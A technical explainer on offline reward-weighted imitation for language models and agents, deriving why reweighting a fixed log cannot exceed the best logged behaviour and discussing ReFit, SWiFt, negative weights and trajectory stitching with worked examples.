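# Why offline reward-weighted imitation cannot exceed the best behaviour in its data

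## Reward-weighted imitation and four meanings of "best behaviour"

Reward-weighted imitation trains a model on a record of past behaviour in which every item has a score. The model learns to copy high-scoring items more closely than low-scoring ones. The idea goes back to work on simple learning machines in the late 1980s. Robotics researchers took it up in the 2000s, and forms of it are now an ordinary step in training large language models.

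Reward-weighted imitation combines parts of two better-known methods, plain imitation and reinforcement learning. Plain imitation copies everything in the record, including mistakes. Reinforcement learning has the model act, scores what it does, adjusts it and repeats. Reward-weighted imitation takes its scores from reinforcement learning and its training procedure from imitation, so it takes little compute and is fairly stable. The usual view is that a model trained only on a fixed file of what others have done cannot do better than the best behaviour in that file, but the limit this sets depends on what "best" means.

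### The terms

Suppose a company answers customers' questions by chat and asks them to rate each answer from one to five stars. Let x be the question, y the answer and r the rating, called the reward in the general theory. A policy π(y|x) is any rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer given the question. A language model is a policy in this sense, and so is a human agent's habit of answering password questions one way on most days and another way on the rest.

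After a year the company has a file of questions, answers and ratings, called the logged data. The behaviour policy, written μ, is whoever or whatever produced the answers, such as an older model, the staff or a mixture of the two. Training is offline if it uses only this file and collects no new answers or ratings.

In a conversation with several exchanges, the state is everything written so far, the action is the next message, and the whole recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The return is the sum of the rewards in a trajectory. If the customer rates only once, at the end, the return is that rating. A single rated answer is a one-step trajectory, so much of the theory covers both cases.

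The support of a policy is the set of answers to which it gives a positive probability. If nobody at the company ever offers a refund in reply to a password question, that reply lies outside the support of μ. Coverage is a looser term for how well the file represents the behaviour the company wants its new model to learn. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025), a paper on training objectives for language models, points out that the dataset alone fixes coverage in the offline setting, whereas in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own samples.

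### The objective and its weights

Plain imitation adjusts the model so that the logged answers become as probable as possible. Reward-weighted imitation does the same with a weight on each example:

maximise Σᵢ w(rᵢ) log π(yᵢ|xᵢ)

The sum is over the logged examples, and w is a nonnegative function of the reward. Giving an example a weight of 2 has the same effect as including it twice, and giving it a weight of 0 has the same effect as removing it. If every weight is 1, the formula is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to train a language model on examples.

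The restriction to non-negative weights keeps training stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) explains what happens without it. If a bad answer has weight −1, the model can raise the objective by making that answer less probable. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the objective can keep rising indefinitely, and optimising it eventually ruins the model. Dropping the bad answers makes the objective bounded above and the training stable, but it also discards whatever the model could have learned from them. The paper's own algorithm keeps the bad answers and reduces their influence as the model stops producing them, so it is not strictly reward-weighted imitation.

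Three weights are common: the reward itself, w = r; the exponential, w = exp(r/β), where the trainer picks a positive β; and keep-or-discard filtering, where w is 1 for examples above a threshold and 0 for the rest. Suppose the company's file holds three answers to the same password question. Answer A, "please contact support", makes up 50% of the file and earns one star. Answer B, a link to a help page, makes up 30% and earns three. Answer C, step-by-step instructions, makes up 20% and earns five. The table shows each answer's share of the total training weight.

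| Answer | Stars | Plain imitation | w = r | w = exp(r/β), β = 1 | Keep only five stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 20.8% | 3.7% | 0% |
| B | 3 | 30% | 37.5% | 16.3% | 0% |
| C | 5 | 20% | 41.7% | 80.1% | 100% |
| Average stars at these shares | | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

A model flexible enough to fit any mixture of the three learns to answer in these proportions. All three weights beat plain imitation, but they differ in how strongly they favour the highest-reward examples in the data.

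With w = r, the relative weights depend on where the reward scale has its zero. If the company awarded 101, 103 and 105 points instead of one, three and five stars, the weights would be almost equal and the method would be close to plain imitation. Exponential weights avoid this problem because adding a constant to every reward multiplies every weight by the same factor. A large β makes these weights nearly uniform, while a very small β puts nearly all the weight on the best examples.

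Exponential weighting can favour a worse answer when rewards are noisy. Suppose one answer earns five stars half the time and one star otherwise, while another reliably earns four. The first answer is worse because it averages only three stars. Under exp(r) with β = 1, however, its average weight is about 76, against 55 for the reliable answer, so training favours it. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that increasing transformations of the reward can change which policy is optimal, contrary to an earlier claim in the field. They allow only linear transformations in their own proofs.

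Filtering is the crudest choice and very common. If the threshold is five stars, it discards a four-star answer just as it does a one-star answer. It suits tasks with a clear pass or fail, such as mathematics problems with known answers. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) has a language model generate solutions, then fine-tunes once on those with reward 1, which it describes as a form of offline reinforcement learning. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains agents to operate a computer. It fine-tunes only on verified trajectories, enlarging the training set from round to round, then switches to reinforcement learning in live environments to get past what it calls a capability plateau.

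### Why a higher objective means more reward

The company cares about V(π), the average rating that the new model will earn once it answers customers itself. The objective instead contains the log-probability of old answers. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) connects the two with a short argument that requires rewards to be zero or positive. We omit the question x to simplify the notation.

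The average reward of the new model is the sum over all answers of π(y) r(y). Write u(y) = π(y)/μ(y) for the factor by which the new model has made an answer more or less common than it was in the log. Then

V(π) = Σ μ(y) u(y) r(y)

which expresses the new model's reward as an average over the old policy's answers. This step assumes that the new model stays within the support of μ. If it strays outside, the sum misses whatever it earns there. Since rewards are never negative, the equals sign then becomes "at least", and the rest of the argument goes through.

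For every positive u, it is true that u ≥ 1 + log u. (The curve log u lies below the straight line u − 1 and touches it at one point, u = 1.) Substituting the smaller quantity gives

V(π) ≥ Σ μ(y) r(y) (1 + log π(y) − log μ(y))

Now separate the part that depends on the new model from the part that does not:

V(π) ≥ Σ μ(y) r(y) log π(y) + C, where C = Σ μ(y) r(y) (1 − log μ(y))

C contains only the old policy and the rewards, so training cannot change it. The first term is the average of r log π(y) over answers from μ. This is the objective above with w = r, apart from division by the number of examples and the sampling error of a finite dataset. Maximising the objective therefore raises a lower bound on the model's expected reward.

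The floor equals the true value when π = μ, because u is then 1 everywhere. Mukherjee and colleagues write that the objective itself equals the expected reward at that point, but this is a slip, because the equality needs the constant C. Their practical conclusion still holds. Any policy with a higher objective than μ earns more than μ, because its floor is above V(μ).

Away from that point, the floor falls below the true average reward. In the password example, both start at 2.4 stars. For the model that training with w = r produces, the floor is 2.9 and the true average is 3.4. A model that always gives answer C earns five stars, the most available in the file, but its floor is minus infinity because it gives zero probability to answers A and B, which both carry positive weight. So the policy that maximises the objective is not the policy that earns the most reward, even among the answers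 in the file. Once the model has moved away from μ, a further rise in the objective no longer guarantees a further rise in reward.

Long trajectories make this worse because the ratio u for a whole trajectory is the product of the ratios at each step. If a model makes each of 20 actions 1.2 times as probable as before, the whole trajectory becomes about 38 times as probable, and the gap between u and 1 + log u is about 34. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore expect their bound to be loose in practice.

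The same derivation works for the other weights if w(r) replaces r, but it then gives a lower bound on the average of w(r). For filtering, this average is the share of answers that pass the threshold, which is sensible to maximise. For the exponential weight, it is the average of exp(r/β), which can diverge from the average rating, as the gamble above shows.

### Two algorithms: ReFit and SWiFt

Mukherjee and colleagues turned the bound into a procedure for conversations, which they call ReFit, for reward-weighted fine-tuning. The probability of a conversation is a product of two kinds of terms: the chance that the model writes each message, and the chance that the user replies as recorded. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the user's terms drop out because they do not depend on the model. What remains is

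r(τ) Σₜ log π(aₜ | history up to step t)

for each trajectory τ, where aₜ is the model's message at step t. Every message in the conversation gets the same weight, the reward of the whole, whether it helped or not. This bears directly on stitching, the joining of good parts from different trajectories. ReFit samples a set of conversations from the starting model, records their rewards, and goes through the file once, taking an ordinary fine-tuning step for each conversation with the step multiplied by its reward.

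If all rewards lie between 9 and 10, weighting by the raw reward hardly separates good conversations from bad ones and mostly adds noise. The variant SWiFt therefore samples several conversations for each task, subtracts their mean reward from each reward, divides by their standard deviation, and uses the result as the weight. Conversations with below-average rewards get negative weights, so SWiFt doesn't meet the definition of reward-weighted imitation, and the inequality no longer gives a lower bound. Mukherjee and colleagues instead prove an upper bound on the approximation error, which can be large if the model moves far from the data.

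They tested both on six question-answering datasets with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, once with written-out reasoning and once without, using 500 tasks per dataset and three turns per conversation. GPT-4o, a commercial language model, scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the overall score served as the reward. The most informative comparison is with STaR-GATE, which fine-tunes only on the highest-scoring trajectories. From the same logged conversations, ReFit reached higher accuracy in nine of the twelve settings. On the science questions of the ARC dataset, with reasoning, the starting model scored 38%, STaR-GATE 70% and ReFit 79%. However, the margin was smaller than one standard error in four of the nine wins, and STaR-GATE did better on ARC without reasoning. On this evidence, weighting examples by their actual reward seems to work somewhat better than applying a hard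 threshold.

One result fits the theory badly. On CoSQL, a dataset of conversations about database queries, ReFit with reasoning raised accuracy from 20% to 65%, but the overall score, which was used as the weight, fell from 5.65 to 4.91. GPT-4o's separate score for correctness also fell. The bound applies to the average reward on the tasks and scores used in training, for a model that improves the weighted objective. It gives no guarantee for a finite training run on a real network when the tasks are new.

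### From payoff rules to language models

An early form of reward-weighted imitation is the "relative payoff procedure", which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 1989. This learning rule does not work by small steps up the gradient of the reward. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) explained why it works by mapping it onto expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical technique for fitting a model through a series of easier fits. They showed circumstances in which the rule is guaranteed to raise the average return, even though it can change the parameters by large amounts.

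Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-Weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, extended the framework to robots. Many learning methods at the time either needed too much computation or required the robot to try random policies, which is not feasible on a physical machine. For tasks with an immediate reward, they reduced the problem to a regression weighted by an adaptively transformed reward, a method still called reward-weighted regression. They reported that the robot learned smoothly, "without dangerous jumps in solution space".

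Classical reward-weighted imitation is a loop, which Štrupl and colleagues describe as sampling a batch of trajectories from the current policy, fitting a new policy to them with return weights, and repeating the process from the new policy. They prove that this loop converges to the optimal policy when the policy can take any form. Offline reward-weighted imitation performs only one iteration, on a fixed dataset, so their proof does not apply to it.

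Work on language models reached the same formula by analysing ordinary fine-tuning on good examples. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that fine-tuning on a filtered dataset maximises a lower bound on expected reward when the reward is sparse, and that adding importance weights to the examples tightens the bound. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the fine-tuning gradient as that of a reinforcement learner whose reward is 1 for reproducing the reference answer and 0 otherwise, divided by the model's probability of that answer. The division gives very large weights to answers the model considers unlikely. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies the loss at each token (a word or piece of a word) by the probability the model gives that token. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters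 trained on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions, Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 15.9% to 31.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions raised it to 18.0%.

The choice of weights can thus matter a great deal even when the data is fixed, and it can make a model worse. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) analyses Dynamic Fine-Tuning as reward-weighted regression with a tighter bound and finds a feedback loop in which the model concentrates on examples to which it already assigns high probability, making them more probable still. After training on 10,000 medical questions, the model averaged 29.2% on medical benchmarks, down from 31.4% before training. Adding a penalty for departing from the starting model raised the average to 42.0%. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats ordinary fine-tuning as a policy gradient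 with a fixed reward of 1. It subtracts the model's current chance of success from that reward, which shifts training toward questions the model still gets wrong.

These are gains over plain imitation. They provide little evidence about the limit set by the data, since a model that solves 32% of competition problems after training on expert solutions presumably still performs below the level of those solutions.

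### What the method saves

Mukherjee and colleagues single out two ongoing burdens of ordinary reinforcement learning. The model must produce fresh samples each time its parameters change, and something must be able to score any sample it might produce. For a chat service, scoring usually requires training a reward model, a second network that predicts how customers would rate a new answer. Reward-weighted imitation needs neither fresh samples nor a reward model, because it trains only on the answers in the file, which already have ratings.

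The method is also easy to implement. Each training step is a fine-tuning step multiplied by a number, so existing software needs only small changes. The method also doesn't use the ratios π/μ, which can become very large over long sequences. It still needs recorded rewards. In the ReFit experiments, GPT-4o supplied them, so Mukherjee and colleagues didn't train a reward model but did rely on an existing model as a judge.

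The ceiling also comes from this restriction to the dataset. The training procedure never evaluates answers outside it, so it cannot identify which of them are good.

### Four benchmarks

Suppose a task is a sequence of 20 independent decisions. At each one, the behaviour policy tossed a fair coin to choose between an option worth 0 and an option worth 1. It never tried a third option, worth 2. The logged data are 1,000 trajectories, each with its return. "The best behaviour in the data" could mean at least three things here, and critics of offline training often have a fourth in mind.

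| Benchmark | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour average | What μ earns on average | 10 |
| Best logged trajectory | The highest return in the file | typically 17 |
| Best supported policy | The best policy that uses only actions recorded in each state, in any combination | 20 |
| True optimum | The best policy that uses any action at all | 40 |

The behaviour average is 20 × ½ = 10. If each choice is a fair coin toss, a trajectory has about a 1 in 776 chance of making at least 17 good choices out of 20. The best of a thousand trajectories makes at least 17 good choices about 72% of the time, and 18 or more only about 18% of the time. The best logged score therefore depends on the dataset, and with five million trajectories it would almost certainly be 20.

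The best supported policy takes the option worth 1 every time, for a score of 20. Each of those 20 choices appears in the file about 500 times, but only about one run in a million contains all of them. This gap between 17 and 20 exists only when there are several decisions. For a single rated answer, the best supported policy gives the best logged answer.

The file does not, however, contain enough information to identify the true optimum. If the third option were worth −100, the file would be exactly the same, and any offline method would train the same model from it, however it weighted the entries.

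When the weights attach to whole trajectories and the model fits the weighted data exactly, the "best behaviour" that offline reward-weighted imitation cannot exceed is the best logged trajectory, which has a return of 17. This limit applies to the trained model's average return. A single lucky run can beat 17, as can a lucky run of the behaviour policy. Methods that weight each step separately, or that learn how valuable each situation is, have a higher limit of 20.

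Training can fall far short of the ceiling of 17. Suppose the trainer weights each trajectory by its return. At any one decision, trajectories that took the good option have an average return of 10.5 and the others average 9.5, so the good option's share rises from 50% of the log to 52.5% of the training weight. A model that copies these proportions earns 20 × 0.525 = 10.5 on average. Keeping only trajectories with a return of 13 or more leaves about 130 of the thousand and raises the average to roughly 13.7. To reach 17, the trainer must discard all but the top one or two trajectories, which leaves almost nothing to train on.

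## Why reweighting cannot produce a response that was never logged

With one prompt and one response, simple algebra gives a single formula for both what reward-weighted imitation learns and how much reward the result earns. The ceiling on that reward follows from the formula.

### The exact optimum

Let μ(y) be the share of the file that response y makes up. In a very large file this share matches the probability that the behaviour policy gives y. The objective, per logged example, is

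Σ μ(y) w(y) log π(y)

Call the average weight Z, so that Z = Σ μ(y) w(y), and define q(y) = μ(y) w(y)/Z. The values q(y) are non-negative and sum to 1, so q is itself a policy, and the objective equals Z times Σ q(y) log π(y). The best choice of π is q. To see this, take the inequality log u ≤ u − 1 again, this time with u = π(y)/q(y), and sum over the responses for which q is positive:

Σ q log(π/q) ≤ Σ q (π/q − 1) = Σ π − 1 ≤ 0

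The left side reaches zero only when π = q. A model that can represent any policy, trained all the way to the optimum, therefore learns

π(y) = μ(y) w(y) / Z

In *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that with w = r, each gradient step moves the model closer to this reweighted distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler distance. They also prove that, for a simple model with one adjustable score per response, training on one fixed batch leaves at least a fixed fraction of the gap to the best response, no matter how many gradient steps it runs.

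Multiplying the formula by r(y) and summing gives the expected reward of the trained model as E[wr]/E[w], where E is the average over the file. By the definition of covariance, E[wr] = E[w]E[r] + Cov(w, r), so

new expected reward = old expected reward + Cov(w, r)/E[w]

If the weight rises with the reward, their covariance is positive unless all the rewards are equal. With w = r, the gain is the variance of the rewards divided by their mean. If every response in the file earns about the same reward, reweighting therefore gains almost nothing.

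The new expected reward is an average of logged rewards, with non-negative shares that sum to 1, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest only if every response with a lower reward has weight zero. A response missing from the file has μ(y) = 0, and multiplying by any finite weight leaves its probability at zero. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) proves a formal version for agents that choose among a finite set of learned action codes. Reweighting towards higher-value actions cannot lower the expected value, and it cannot give probability to an action outside the reference policy's support. If every weight is zero, as when no logged answer to a prompt passes the filter, Z is zero and the formula is undefined, so the proof keeps the reference policy in that case.

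The argument assumes fixed data, non-negative weights and a model that fits the weighted data exactly. New samples would change μ. A network that fits inexactly can assign probability to responses that were never logged, whether good or bad.

Here μ describes the logged file, not the model that may have produced it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a language model normally gives every allowed finite sequence some positive probability, so a response is rarely outside a model's support in the literal sense. A response can be inside the support and still be too unlikely to appear in any practical amount of sampling. If a language model produced the log, its support is therefore close to useless as a limit on what training could find, and the limit comes instead from the responses recorded in the log.

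### A worked example

Suppose the file holds four different responses to one prompt, and a fifth response, worth 2, never occurs in it.

| Response | Reward | Share of log | w = r | exp(r/0.1) | exp(r/0.05) | Keep only 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 50% | 24.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30% | 36.4% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 19% | 36.9% | 67.8% | 25.8% | 0% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1% | 2.4% | 26.4% | 74.1% | 100% |
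| 5 | 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected reward | | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Effective sample | | 100% | 75% | 11% | 1.8% | 1% |

The covariance identity gives the same figures. The logged rewards have a variance of 0.057 and a mean of 0.412, and 0.057/0.412 is 0.138, which is the gain from 0.41 to 0.55 under linear weights.

Sharper weights bring the model closer to the cap of 1.0 but reduce the effective sample size, shown in the last row. This is (Σw)²/Σw², the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same statistical precision. With 1,000 logged responses, the effective sample size is roughly 106 under exp(r/0.1) and 18 under exp(r/0.05). Filtering for the top reward leaves exactly ten responses. If those ten share some accidental feature, such as a joke in the first line, the model learns that feature too.

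Response 5 shows why the file matters more than the behaviour policy. Suppose the policy produces this response once in a million tries. With unlimited data, weighting by exp(r/0.1) would raise its share from one in a million to about 37%, because its weight is e²⁰, or nearly half a billion. But a file of 1,000 responses has only a 0.1% chance of containing it. In the other 99.9% of cases, the file has no copy of it to reweight, whatever the value of β.

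### Negative weights

SWiFt gives up the second premise, because its below-average conversations get negative weights.

Subtracting a constant V, usually called a baseline, from every reward in the example gives the weights w = r − V. The covariance stays the same and the average weight falls, so the formula predicts an expected reward of 0.412 + 0.057/(0.412 − V). For V = 0.2 this is 0.68, which is valid because the lowest weight is zero. For V = 0.35 it is 1.33, which is above every reward in the file and would require assigning response 1 a probability of −121%. No model can do that, so the formula no longer describes what training does. When V is the mean reward, which is what SWiFt subtracts, Z is zero and the formula is undefined.

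With a negative weight, the objective also has no upper limit. It is infinite for any policy that never gives response 1 and gives each of the other three logged responses some probability. A policy can meet both conditions whether it spends nine times out of ten giving the unlogged response 5 or writing gibberish. The objective cannot distinguish between these policies because it pushes probability away from bad responses without specifying where it should go. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly write in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that the basic negative objective "specifies no learning target".

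So negative weights can take a model past the best logged reward, but the logged data doesn't direct it there. Whether the model gets there depends on where it starts and how the optimiser changes it.

In a model with one adjustable score per response, when the mean reward is subtracted, each response's score changes at a constant rate, μ(y) times the difference between its reward and the mean. The rates are −0.106, 0.026, 0.074 and 0.006 for the four logged responses. Response 3 rises fastest because it is both good and common, and it eventually takes all the probability. The model's average reward then stays at 0.8, and the probability of response 4 falls to zero, even though response 4 is in the file and has a reward of 1.0. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) has a three-action example of the same failure.

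*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives a "squeezing effect" for updates that only penalise an output. Most of the probability taken from that output goes to whichever output the model already favoured, and the effect is stronger when the penalised output was unlikely to begin with. This result describes a single update, so it does not settle where the probability goes over a whole training run. The study of negative learning quoted above followed whole runs, checking at intermediate points whether the negative part of the update moved the model towards the responses it eventually gave. In purely negative training, it did so throughout. In direct preference optimisation, which raises preferred answers and lowers rejected ones, the positive part accounted for nearly all of this movement on prompts like those in the training set. On a related but different set of prompts, the negative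 part at first moved the model away from its eventual responses and only later became the main contributor towards them. SWiFt also mixes positive and negative weights, so the squeezing effect alone is probably a poor guide to how it behaves.

Le Roux and colleagues explain the instability by splitting the loss into parts. When all rewards are positive, subtracting a positive baseline pushes the model away from the logged distribution, and a larger baseline pushes harder. In the example, subtracting the mean makes this push exactly as strong as the pull towards the reweighted distribution.

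They tested this by having Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each of 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems, scoring the solutions +1 or −1, and training the model on them without any penalty for moving away from its starting point. With the raw weights, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most outputs did not state an answer in the required form. Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but ended up well below their own method, which keeps the bad answers but reduces their influence. The best results came when positive examples carried only about 10–20% of the effective weight, so the bad answers do contain useful information. However, the experiment could not have shown a model exceeding the best reward in its data, because a correct answer already has the highest reward on this scale.

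A milder remedy is to lower the baseline. Arnal and colleagues, in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove that training on old samples improves the policy when the baseline is below the expected reward, and conclude that such training should rely more on good examples than on bad ones. Lowering the baseline is safer because lowering it by δ adds δ Σ μ(y) log π(y) to the objective, which is plain imitation of the logged responses. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets this term as a form of pessimism that keeps the model from favouring responses whose reward it overestimates. Once δ is large enough to make every weight non-negative, the closed form and the ceiling both hold again.

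SWiFt did not collapse in Mukherjee and colleagues' tests, probably because they trained for only one pass over a small dataset. It had the highest accuracy in seven of twelve settings. With written-out reasoning on MathDial, a set of mathematics tutoring dialogues, it raised accuracy from 0% to 19%, compared with 9% for ReFit. But the score that both methods trained on fell from 2.01 to 1.88 under SWiFt and rose to 2.38 under ReFit. One dataset is weak evidence, but such a result would be expected when an objective no longer bounds the reward it stands for.

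### When sharp weights reward luck

The worked example gave each response one fixed reward, but real rewards are noisy. Exponential weights can then favour the worse answer, as in the earlier gamble between one and five stars. The loss in average reward can be large, even with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

Suppose the log contains two actions equally often. The safe action always gets a reward of 0.5. The gamble gets 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.1. Imitating the log without weights gives an average reward of 0.30. If each example is weighted by exp(r/0.1), the safe action has weight e⁵, about 148. The gamble has weight e¹⁰, about 22,000, one time in ten and weight 1 otherwise, which averages about 2,200. The model therefore chooses the gamble 94% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.13, less than half that of unweighted imitation.

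The reweighted file has an average recorded reward of 0.97. This overstates how well the model will do, because the model copies only the actions, and the luck is drawn afresh each time it acts. The covariance identity still holds if both w and r are first averaged over the luck for each action. Here those averages have a negative covariance, so reweighting lowers the model's expected reward.

Linear weights avoid this problem. Wang, Chen and colleagues note that a noisy reward enters the linear objective only through its mean, so the covariance becomes the variance of the mean rewards, which cannot be negative. In this example linear weights give an expected reward of 0.43. If the file recorded the same action many times, the trainer could also average its rewards before applying the exponential, which would give 0.49. This is seldom possible for long written answers, because hardly any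 answer occurs twice. A mediocre reply that happened to reach a cheerful customer keeps its five stars, because the file has no other ratings of that reply to average with them.

Because rewards are noisy, the cap on the trained model is the highest true average reward among the logged responses, rather than the highest recorded reward. A good response may have received an unusually low reward the one time it was logged, so its true average can be higher than any reward in the file.

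In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) study a close relative of reward-weighted imitation. The model learns which actions went with which returns, and the user asks for a high return at test time. They show that the resulting policy is the behaviour policy multiplied by the probability that each action produces the requested return, then normalised. This is the closed form above with that probability as the weight, so for a single decision, asking for a return of 1 is the same as training only on the examples that earned 1.

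Their three small examples use a number ε, set here to 0.1. In the first, there is only one action, and it gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1. Asking for 1 yields 0.1 on average, because asking does not change the odds. In the second, the log contains two actions equally often. One always gives 0.9, and the other gives 1 with probability 0.1. Only the second action can produce a 1, so a model asked for 1 always picks it and averages 0.1, while the behaviour policy averaged 0.5. Asking for 0.9 instead would fix this.

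In the third example, no non-negative weighting that depends only on the reward can raise the average reward above 0.5, although always choosing the good action would average 0.9. The good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 but makes up only 10% of the log, while the bad action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and makes up the other 90%. Successes therefore come equally often from both, so a model trained only on successes picks each half the time and averages 0.5, compared with 0.18 for the behaviour policy. Other weightings do no better because the good action is nine times as likely to succeed as the bad one, so they can improve its odds by a factor of at most nine, from one to nine up to even.

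Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove that, in general, the policy falls short of the requested return by at most ε(1/α + 2)H², where ε now bounds the chance that an action has an unusual outcome, α is the share of logged trajectories that reach the requested return, and H is the number of steps. The shortfall is zero if outcomes are deterministic and some logged trajectories reach that return. When outcomes are random, copying rare successes is dangerous because a small α makes the bound large. In the first of the three examples, ε/α equals 1, so the bound is too large to guarantee anything.

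### A test on logged agent runs

In *HARNESSMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) use exponential weights to train a harness, the software around a language model that decides what the model does next, and they state the support limit themselves. Their harness is a small controller that chooses among seven operations: observe, retrieve, call a tool, draft, check, revise and submit. The language model stays frozen during training.

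The training file contains runs from an original harness and from exploratory harnesses, each with a score for the finished task. Yi and Song subtract the average score for the same task, so that an easy task does not make every run on it look good, and weight each run by the exponential of the result. These weights are all positive, even for below-average runs, so subtracting the average here does not cause the problem described above. As in ReFit, every decision in a run has the same weight. Yi and Song write that the method can amplify patterns already in the data but "cannot directly learn strategies outside its support".

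They also extend the covariance identity to any measurable feature of a run, such as whether the agent checked its work. Reweighting changes the feature's average by its covariance with the weight, divided by the average weight. Checking can therefore become more common without being rewarded directly, if it occurs more often in runs that did well for their task. In six controlled domains, the share of test runs with a check before submission rose from 1 in 1,080 to 113 in 1,080. Runs from the original harness almost never included a check, so the examples presumably came from the exploratory harnesses.

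Each of these domains had 80 training tasks and 20 test tasks. Yi and Song also adapted two public benchmarks, τ-bench Retail for customer service and DB-Bench for database questions, and scored them by their own rubric. Each benchmark had 16 training tasks and 20 test tasks. The table gives the percentage-point change in average score from the original harness.

| Setting | Learned controller | Plain imitation | Forced check |
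|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Retail | +18.2 | +8.2 | +0.1 |
| DB-Bench | +13.2 | +5.8 | −0.5 |
| Coding | +10.0 | −8.3 | 0.0 |
| Planning | +2.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 |
| Knowledge work | +1.4 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Research | −0.3 | −4.2 | −0.2 |
| Long memory | −0.3 | −5.8 | 0.0 |
| Multi-tool | −1.3 | −6.8 | +0.3 |

The identity predicts a gain over the average of the log, so the fair comparison is with plain imitation. The learned controller scores higher than plain imitation in all eight settings, by 1.8 to 18.3 points. A user would care about the comparison with the original harness, where the controller makes a large difference in three settings and little or none in the other five.

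Even the large gains need some caution, because every figure rests on 20 test tasks, repeated nine times, and the same scoring procedure produced both the training rewards and the test results. The coding gain appears under a recalibrated scorer, which was used because the original already gave nearly full marks. In the research domain, the controller checked more often but also submitted too early in 25% more of its runs, and its task success rate fell by 2.6 points. Yi and Song note that their identity describes the reweighted file, not the controller in use, which meets new tasks and chooses each operation based on its current state.

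## Why weighting whole trajectories cannot combine partial successes

When a task has several steps, an imitator may be able to stitch moves from different runs into a better run, which it cannot do when the task is a single response. In the 20-decision example, every move needed for the perfect score of 20 appears in the data, though no single run contains them all. Stitching requires two trajectories that pass through a common state, so that the learner can follow one to that state and the other from there.

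*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) describes stitching as characteristic of methods that use dynamic programming, which computes values backwards from later states. Trajectory weighting instead gives every step of a run the same credit, as ReFit does with every message in a conversation.

### Two junctions

At the start of a small task, "up" earns 1 and "down" earns 0. Both lead to the same middle state, where "left" earns 1 and "right" earns 0. The log holds two runs, up-right and down-left, each with a return of 1. The best route is up-left, which earns 2, and both of its moves are in the log.

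Any weighting based on return gives the two runs the same weight. A policy whose actions depend only on its current position therefore learns to go up half the time at the start and left half the time in the middle.

| Route | Return | Share of log | Share under state-based policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, right | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| Down, left | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| Up, left | 2 | 0% | 25% |
| Down, right | 0 | 0% | 25% |
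| Average return | | 1 | 1 |

The policy takes the best route one time in four and the worst route just as often, so its average stays at 1. A history-based policy, which remembers how it reached the middle, learns to go right after going up and left after going down. It therefore copies one of the two logged runs each time and always earns 1.

Unequal weights do not help either. If up-right has a share p of the weight, the state-based policy goes up with probability p and left with probability 1 − p, so its average return is p + (1 − p) = 1. Each run contains one good move and one bad one, so increasing one run's weight makes its good move more likely and the other run's good move less likely by the same amount.

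### The general result

The same cancellation happens in any deterministic world with additive rewards. Suppose the log has N runs of T steps, all starting from the same state. Run i has return Rᵢ and weight wᵢ, and the weights sum to 1. Taking action a in state s at step t always gives the same reward rₜ(s,a) and leads to the same next state. The policy sees the state and the step number.

Start with what training produces. Let dₜ(s,a) be the total weight of the runs that are in state s at step t and take action a there, and let dₜ(s) be the total weight of the runs in that state at that step. The objective splits into a separate problem for each state and step:

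maximise Σₐ dₜ(s,a) log πₜ(a|s)

This is the single-response problem again, and it has the same solution:

πₜ(a|s) = dₜ(s,a) / dₜ(s)

Now let the trained policy act, and let pₜ(s) be the probability that it is in state s at step t. At the first step, p and d agree, because everything begins at the same start. If they agree at step t, the probability that the policy is in s and takes a is

pₜ(s) πₜ(a|s) = dₜ(s) × dₜ(s,a)/dₜ(s) = dₜ(s,a)

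Each state-action pair leads to the same next states under the policy as in the logged runs, so p and d also agree at step t + 1. By induction they agree at every step. The policy never enters a state that no weighted run visited, so it doesn't matter that training leaves its behaviour there undefined.

The expected return follows by adding up rewards:

V(π) = Σₜ Σₛ,ₐ dₜ(s,a) rₜ(s,a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Rᵢ ≤ maxᵢ Rᵢ

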